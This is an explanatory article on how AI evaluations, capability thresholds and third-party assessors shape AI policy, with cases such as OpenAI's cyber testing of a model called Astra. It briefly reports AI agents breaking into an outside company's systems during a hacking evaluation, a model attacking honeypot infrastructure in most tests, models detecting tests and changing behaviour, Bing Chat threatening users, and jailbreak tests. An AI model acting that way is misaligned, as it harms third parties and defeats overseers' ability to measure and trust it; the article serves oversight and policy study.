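# How AI measurement and evaluation shape policy before AI systems become dangerous

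## What do AI evaluations measure, and what is a dangerous capability level?

An AI evaluation is a structured test run to support a claim about what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or what happens when people use it. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks began as research tools, but Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that companies now use them as criteria for releasing models, and that they also appear in procurement guidelines and public policy.

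Since 2023 the leading developers have also tied evaluations to safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

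### One evaluation from start to finish

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to treat a new model, GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking skills had grown sharply. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. The claim at issue was that Astra had reached "Critical", the upper of two levels for cybersecurity in the company's framework. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions. It can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal. (An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a way of controlling the software. Security researchers call a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about a zero-day.)

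OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model develops exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but a perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. The training data may also have contained the test items or their solutions, a problem called contamination. So OpenAI built a second set of tasks from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

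The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. OpenAI ran Astra with the wider access that it gives defenders under a programme named Daybreak Blue, rather than with the public's default settings. Anthropic (2026) records in its framework's changelog that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

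OpenAI scored the V8 tasks by how often the model achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning that an attacker could run any code on the target, and also counted how much text the model generated. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had placed one level lower, at "High". Astra succeeded much more often, used far less text, and found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. The comparison shows improvement over the earlier model, but not how Astra would fare against a skilled person. Many evaluations lack such human baselines, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

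Tests on known flaws could not show whether Astra could find unknown ones. OpenAI also had experts lead assessments of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra found new flaws in both. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the Critical definition. That conclusion was a judgement rather than a direct measurement, because the definition requires "many" systems and the expert-led examples OpenAI published cover one browser and one operating system.

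### Five kinds of measurement

**Benchmarks of ability** are easy to repeat, so they are useful for tracking how quickly AI systems improve. One common format in security is capture-the-flag, a contest in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A jump like that is evidence about real attacks only to the extent that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability people say it measures.

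**Uplift studies** compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Anthropic ran a similar study of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, but had no group working without the model. Of the 32 participants, half worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and half on one about rare earths. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The figures for time saved are also people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, whereas a full uplift study would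 measure the difference against a group working unaided.

**Tests of behaviour** measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models in a simulation without their usual cyber safeguards, and it cautions that the figures do not describe normal use.

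**Tests of safeguards** measure the protections around an ability. OpenAI tested both models with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra was therefore better protected, although it was the more dangerous model by the first kind of measurement, so neither result can replace the other. OpenAI also places automatic filters and later monitoring behind the model's refusals, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is not the share of attacks that would succeed in practice.

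**Measurement of systems in use** replaces test items with real sessions, users and incidents. Weidinger and colleagues argue for it by comparison with medicine, where some side effects appear only once large and varied populations take a drug. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and regulators adjusted the recommended dosage for young men and boys. AI has less evidence of this kind. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. One measure of systems in use is how often a safeguard interrupts people. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The figure dates from launch day, so it cannot reflect long public use.

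### How a company words a dangerous capability level

A dangerous capability level is a stated degree of ability in one domain at which a company or government considers extra safeguards or restrictions necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, defines it similarly, as abilities that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations". Google DeepMind calls these "critical capability levels", while OpenAI and Anthropic call them "capability thresholds". The word "threshold" can mislead, because in the stricter sense it means a measured value at which a rule or commitment requires action. A dangerous capability level describes an ability in words, so someone still has to decide which test results would show that a model has it.

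For example, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 defines two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic elsewhere calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model is at CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model is at CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

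Footnotes clarify several of the terms in CB-2. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best programmes. "A small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. The harm has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This last footnote matters most, because a fixed baseline keeps many small improvements from adding up unnoticed, as they could if each model were compared only with the one before it.

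At CB-1, Anthropic commits to maintaining automatic filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, continual searches for jailbreaks, and security controls. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early.

Neither level contains a test score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has reached a level. Its level for automated AI research comes closer to a threshold in the strict sense. Anthropic will treat that level as reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress runs at twice the rate the company would expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and automation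 is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81.

### What "before" means in each domain

AI systems reach different dangerous capability levels at different times, so there is no single date by which to prepare. By late 2026, they had reached some of these levels but not others.

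In hacking, models had reached capability thresholds that their developers set. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level in its *Preparedness Framework*. It released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, and it placed Astra at Critical in September. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. Anthropic's table of levels has no row for hacking, but the company still kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. It now sells one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations apply for access to Mythos.

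In biology, several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 abilities. It has not found any to be at CB-2, but it has become less confident in that judgment. In June 2026, it called the judgment for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

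For automated AI research, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and had not crossed the threshold for accelerating research either. A developer can still test for this capability and prepare before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind has tried to prepare earlier for dangerous capabilities in general. It applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

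### Measurement, interpretation and policy

Arguments about AI tests often confuse a measurement with its interpretation and with the policy chosen in response. All three were distinct in OpenAI's handling of Astra. In early August OpenAI had measurements in the form of preliminary scores and expert assessments. It interpreted them in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Its policy was to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at Critical, yet two days later it released the model broadly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It loosened the policy despite the more alarming finding because it had meanwhile strengthened the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

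Policy can also change while a model's abilities stay the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August 2026 so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless work, and the change didn't require it to reassess what the model could do.

Experts disagree mostly about the middle step. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 findings, concludes that the verdict on CB-2 depends mostly on human-run exercises in which the model failed to offer sound strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Mowshowitz accepts the same verdict for Mythos 5.2 but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He thinks Anthropic is wrong about automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI is speeding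 up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's definition concerns doubled progress in what AI systems can do, and explicitly not doubled researcher productivity, so METR's estimate, though very close to a doubling, counts against the company only to the extent that it measures progress in what AI systems can do.

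## Why build the capacity to measure before the danger arrives?

Governments often have to decide how to treat AI systems before they have clear evidence of what the systems can do or what harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on weak evidence, they may adopt rules that achieve nothing or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to the danger. The dilemma arises largely because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

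Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments decide which models need extra scrutiny by how much computing power the developer used in training. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. A rule that counts only training could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, described the same dilemma with more stress on how late evidence can arrive. Policymakers need evidence to make decisions, the panel writes, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Part of the problem is that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers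 choose to share. The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and measurement that continues after release.

The two accounts agree closely, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the earlier report when it sets out the dilemma. Both accounts gather and weigh existing research, and neither recommends particular policies. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report (UN News, 2026).

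In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes three successive tasks: generating evidence, synthesising it, and establishing what experts agree on. Writing before the UN's AI panel existed, he called the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but found no established process for the third task. His model was the UN's climate panel, whose authors reach agreement through discussion rather than votes, use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, and record dissent.

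A synthesis can only use measurements that already exist. The 2026 International AI Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover OpenAI's first release of a model at the High level for hacking or its later finding that Astra was at the Critical level. The United Nations (2026) expects its panel to publish shorter briefs between reports, which may reduce the delay. But the panel lists questions that nobody can yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI increases the risk of an intentionally created pandemic. The panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

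### The case for starting early

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating a measurement over time to reveal changes. Governments already used figures this way to manage the economy and plan roads. For AI, they mostly convened experts as problems came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

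Facial recognition was one of Whittlestone and Clark's main examples. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unequally for people of different genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic differences. Gender Shades had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so public work on measurement had made an independent test easier. But both audits examined systems that companies were already selling. Whittlestone and Clark think governments could have looked for bias sooner if they had been following the research.

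Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen without this capacity. Companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to address, surprised policymakers would write hurried laws, and the private sector would fund measurement that suited its commercial interests. The UN panel's finding that developers largely design their own safety evaluations is close to the last prediction. The 2021 proposal would have solved only part of that problem, because it called for governments to test what an ordinary customer could obtain. Such tests would not have covered Astra when OpenAI restricted its internal work on the model in August 2026, because ordinary customers could not use it yet.

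One reason to start early is that researchers can't go back and collect a baseline. They can rerun an old model if someone has kept it, but they can't go back and measure what people could do before they used AI. Once most biology students use AI every day, researchers running an uplift study will struggle to find participants who learned their skills without it, and telling people to work unaided for a day will not recreate such a group. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2 has the same problem, because it can be no more accurate than the records of what teams could do that year. The UN panel describes a similar gap in research on how AI affects people and societies, where studies capture single points in time but don't track the cumulative effect.

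Tests also take time to validate, because researchers have to learn what the scores mean and whether they predict how a model behaves in use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many of them mainly reflected a model's general capabilities. A government that relied on one of these benchmarks could have mistaken a more capable model for a safer one. Some abilities are hard to test at all. Whittlestone and Clark point out that in robotics, experiments are expensive, the hardware breaks, and physical conditions differ so much that laboratories cannot easily compare results.

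Early measurement can also make political agreement easier. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arrive can still agree on which test result would change their minds. Some companies and governments turn such agreements into if-then commitments, which specify in advance how they will respond to a given finding. Agreement is harder once the results are in, because each side can see which test favours it. The losing side may still attack a test it accepted beforehand, but it will have to explain why it accepted the test.

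### How much time does a ready-made test save?

Suppose an AI ability becomes dangerous at eight times today's level, building a test for it takes 6 months, and making a rule takes another 12. These numbers are hypothetical. Reaching the dangerous level takes three doublings, so the time remaining is three times the doubling time.

If ability doubles every 4 months, it will reach the dangerous level in 12 months. A government that has to build the test before making the rule needs 18 months, so it finishes 6 months late, when ability is nearly three times the dangerous level. If the test already exists, the government needs only the 12 months for the rule and finishes just in time. If ability doubles every 8 months instead, 24 months remain, and even a government that starts from nothing finishes 6 months early.

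| Ability doubles every | Time until the danger | Rule, if the test must first be built | Rule, if the test already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 9 months late | 3 months late |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months late | just in time |
| 5 months | 15 months | 3 months late | 3 months early |
| 8 months | 24 months | 6 months early | 12 months early |

The existing test saves 6 months in every row, but it changes whether the rule is on time only if the doubling time is at least 4 months and less than 6. With faster progress the rule is late anyway, and with slower progress the government has time to build the test.

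A government would not know at the start which row applied, but it could find out by measuring repeatedly. After 6 months, ability would have grown about 2.8-fold if it doubled every 4 months and about 1.7-fold if it doubled every 8. This range is plausible, since the UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, though task length is not a measure of danger.

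The example also leaves out several complications. Officials could draft the rule while researchers build the test, and if both started at once, they would finish in 12 months without a head start. But the officials would be writing a rule around an untried test. Twelve months is also quick for a major law. If the rule took 24 months, it would come 12 months late in the four-month case even with the test ready, so a government that expected fast progress would have to prepare the rule in advance too. And in practice nobody knows whether the danger lies at eight times today's level. If it lies at four times, only 8 months remain in the four-month case, and a rule that takes 12 months would come 4 months late even with the test ready.

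### Can a demand for evidence become an excuse?

AI researchers disagreed in 2024 and 2025 about how much evidence a government should demand before it acts. Bommasani and nineteen colleagues set out one position in *Science* in July 2025. They want governments to use evidence when making policy and to adopt policies that produce more of it. They think governments should give developers incentives to evaluate models before release and to work with trusted outsiders. They also want developers and testers to publish test conditions, including how much time and access the testers had and whether the developer paid them.

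The group would also require major companies to tell the public and officials more about their safety practices. It wants governments to track harm after release, because AI still lacks precise standards for who must report an incident and what counts as one. It also asks for legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith. A researcher who uses a jailbreak to measure the risk of misuse may break a company's terms of service and face a ban or a lawsuit. The group sees no need to delay defences that already have good evidence behind them, such as better software security, which would help against human hackers as well as AI.

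Casper and colleagues worry about policymakers demanding too much evidence before they act. They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Researchers also tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure. Unprecedented failures are a particular problem because there is no data on them until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

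Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will help produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process regulation goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine of these as fully in place in the EU and only one, a government AI institute, in each of the United States and the United Kingdom.

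Both groups draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress in 1965 against acting on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They compare these with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to a California AI bill in similar terms. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Bommasani's group similarly notes that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to play up uncertainty, and that fossil fuel companies misled the public while predicting severe harm in internal reports.

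These precedents are good evidence that an industry can use calls for more research to delay regulation, but weaker evidence about the motives of people who make such calls about AI. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp. The tobacco industry was also disputing harms that researchers had already documented, whereas the evidence for some AI risks is thin. The fossil fuel case is a closer parallel, because the companies knew things that the public did not. A government that can make its own measurements depends less on what companies choose to reveal.

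The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues were criticising an earlier article, from 2024, in which Bommasani and sixteen others called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the article's four milestones too vague to act on and objected that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to industry. The *Science* article, which came out five months after this criticism, lists its authors' industry positions. Several of its proposals also match goals that Casper and colleagues had set out, including outside evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

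The *Science* group still puts more weight on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools, than Casper and colleagues, who say forecasts of it will always be somewhat speculative. The group also warns against relying absolutely on computing power or cost to decide which developers face obligations. Casper and colleagues defend both measures for process rules, because at worst some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration, but less so for independent risk assessments, which take staff, time and access to the model. Neither paper settles how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what a model may do.

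### Monitoring nuclear tests before the ban

Diplomats who wanted to ban nuclear tests had a similar problem with evidence. A ban on underground explosions would do little good unless other countries could detect violations, and the early measurements were poor. On 19 September 1957 the United States carried out the Rainier test, the first underground nuclear explosion that fully contained its radioactive products. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the seismic signals no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. But *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by a seismologist who later worked on the problem, reports that the Alaska recording contained many signals of similar size within 24 hours.

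At a July 1958 conference of experts in Geneva, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. It would have identified 90% of earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have had to check the other 10%, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 events a year and the United States at 100. Nobody built the network. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that the most important technical issues were all apparent by 1963. Yet a decade later, experts were still meeting occasionally and had not produced a monitoring system.

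After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that the work needed a permanent group with a clear political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from countries outside them. They had to specify a global network of seismic stations, the links between the stations and the centres that would process the data. By August 1991 the group had held thirty-two formal sessions (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

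The experts tried out the system before there was a treaty. In 1978 they began exchanging short summaries of seismic signals by telex. They ran global tests in 1984 and 1991, adding large numbers of full recordings in the second, and began a third in January 1995 with a prototype of a central data centre. Console notes that the tests used mainly natural earthquakes, so the experts could practise without waiting for a nuclear explosion. When governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, two decades after the group began, the treaty's seismic network was already in full-scale trial operation. The other three monitoring networks follow the same model.

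Because of the group's work, governments did not have to start designing a monitoring system when they were finally willing to negotiate a comprehensive ban. A working method of measurement did not produce the treaty by itself, since governments received the group's first report in 1978 and took another 18 years to agree on the ban.

The comparison with AI fails in several places. The physics of an underground explosion did not change between 1976 and 1996, whereas AI systems improve so quickly that they outgrow their tests. Twenty years would be 60 doublings at the four-month rate in the example above. Seismologists could also practise on earthquakes. AI testers have no natural, harmless equivalent of a system with dangerous abilities, so they have to build substitutes and then show that these resemble the real thing. A country could try to muffle an explosion, but some AI models can themselves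 detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. And a seismic station can record an explosion in another country without that country's permission, while an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model.

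## Who can assess frontier AI, and who checks the assessors?

The people who know most about a new AI model tend to work for the company that hopes to sell it. Government institutes, independent evaluators and academics also assess frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. These are all third-party assessors, meaning they are outside the developer, but they differ widely in what they can see, what they may publish and whom they depend on.

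| Group | Access | Resources | Freedom to publish | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything, including unreleased models, training records and customers' use | The most staff and computing power, and knowledge of how the model came about | They choose, apart from a few legal duties | A bad result can delay a product |
| Government institutes | US and UK: unreleased models, if the developer agrees. EU: a legal power to demand access | Public money and classified knowledge | They may withhold findings for security or commercial reasons | Governments also promote and buy AI |
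| Independent evaluators | Anything from public products to internal models | Small specialist staffs, often with free computing credits from developers | Free to judge, but developers may control confidential evidence | They need developers' goodwill and sometimes their money |
| Academics | Public products and open-weight models | Wide expertise but little computing power | Almost complete | Industry grants and jobs |

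### What each group can see

A developer can test every version of a model, including versions without safeguards, and its staff know enough about the training data to look for contamination. But it also has an interest in favourable results. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Companies sometimes report unwelcome results, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra at the Critical level, but the public learned of that result because OpenAI chose to publish it.

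Developers also bring in outsiders, though not always to check their conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes several uses for them in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can test whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different method. They can also lend expertise or extra staff during busy periods, which the Forum calls "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model". A company can therefore truthfully say that outsiders took part in its testing even if none of them judged whether the model was safe.

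Government institutes can draw on secret knowledge that companies don't have, such as what weapons and intelligence agencies know about the steps real attackers find difficult. They can build tests around that knowledge without publishing it. The institutes' resources vary widely. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, whereas the US Congress had allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became CAISI. Japan, Canada, Singapore and several other countries also have institutes, many of which cooperate through an international network.

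AISI and CAISI both depend on developers' consent. By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before release but give it no power to stop a release. A framework that followed a June 2026 executive order lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but it is also voluntary (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

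Even with consent, an institute may not get to test the version that customers will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to verify this, so the public had only OpenAI's word, even though a capable government institute had been involved before the launch.

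The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position because it is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it. The office can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, so it needs a way to decide which experts are qualified and independent.

Governments have conflicts of interest as well. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American business, and governments buy AI for their offices and armed forces. An institute may have good reason to withhold a finding that would help attackers, but the public can't easily tell whether officials withheld it for that reason or to spare a company or themselves embarrassment.

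Independent evaluators tend to be smaller and more specialised. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and what harm they could cause inside an AI company. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them. Epoch AI tracks benchmarks and trends, mostly using released models and public data.

METR's access has grown. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because METR did it under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found. By 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were letting METR test internal models, read their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review unpublished evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote a private report for each company. The companies had no editorial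 control over the public report, but they approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, so readers had to trust that the undisclosed evidence would not have changed their conclusions.

Time and money limit what evaluators can do with their access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators sometimes get days rather than weeks to test a model before release. They often share one capped connection to the model with other testers, so they reach the limit before finishing a large test. Larger tests also need more computing power, and good security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive to build.

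Developers can relieve the shortage, but then the evaluators depend on them. METR used about $400,000 of credits on OpenAI's models when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and a nonprofit might not have managed such an investigation without them. But a company that supplies the credits can influence how thoroughly outsiders investigate it. METR also had to rely on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

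Other evaluators have closer ties to developers. Epoch AI built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI's money and disclosed the funding only in December 2024, after many mathematicians had written problems without knowing about it. Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models and also worked with OpenAI on a method for training models not to scheme. These ties don't show that either group biased a result, but readers need to know about them to judge the work. Groups also differ in how much they depend on developers. A member of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, writes in a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing its official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat".

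Academics usually see only what the public can see, plus the inner workings of open-weight models. They can publish almost anything they find, and people without special access have found real faults. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a proposed law by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black faces and women over men, which Twitter later confirmed. Anyone could check that fault by posting a photograph. Testing whether a new model can help build a weapon is harder, because a university team may need expensive computing, security clearances and a version of the model without safeguards. Academics can also have industry ties, which Casper and colleagues complained about in the case of Bommasani's 2024 article.

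### Why did lawmakers turn to outside assessors in 2026?

California legislators repeatedly tried to require independent AI audits, but by July 2026 no such requirement had become law in the state. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the version that passed did not. Legislators also dropped audit requirements from a 2025 law on companion chatbots and a bill on AI in health care. The committee that analysed SB 813 thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who could conduct audits, which standards auditors should apply, or how to ensure their independence. Trade groups had made the same point when they opposed an earlier bill, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

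Some developers had also changed their position. In 2024 Anthropic supported outside testing but wanted to try out a testing system before standards were set. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a requirement that qualified third parties test models above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Under his proposal, a government could block the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

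Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both mainly regulate the assessors rather than the developers.

SB 813 creates a category of assessor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for choosing IVOs, an application process, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must also consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free of the assessed company's control. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.

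SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm from a certified model, one early version would have had the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. A later version would have set up a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed the commission in August. BSA, a software industry group whose members the standards would have affected, welcomed the change but still considered a California system for IVOs premature.

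AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must give the client a signed report, may not take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would impair its independence, and may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting a job with a client while they are taking part in the audit.

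SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This differs from an evaluation of what a model can do. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and reported the results to the right people. If the tests were poor measures of danger, the company could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

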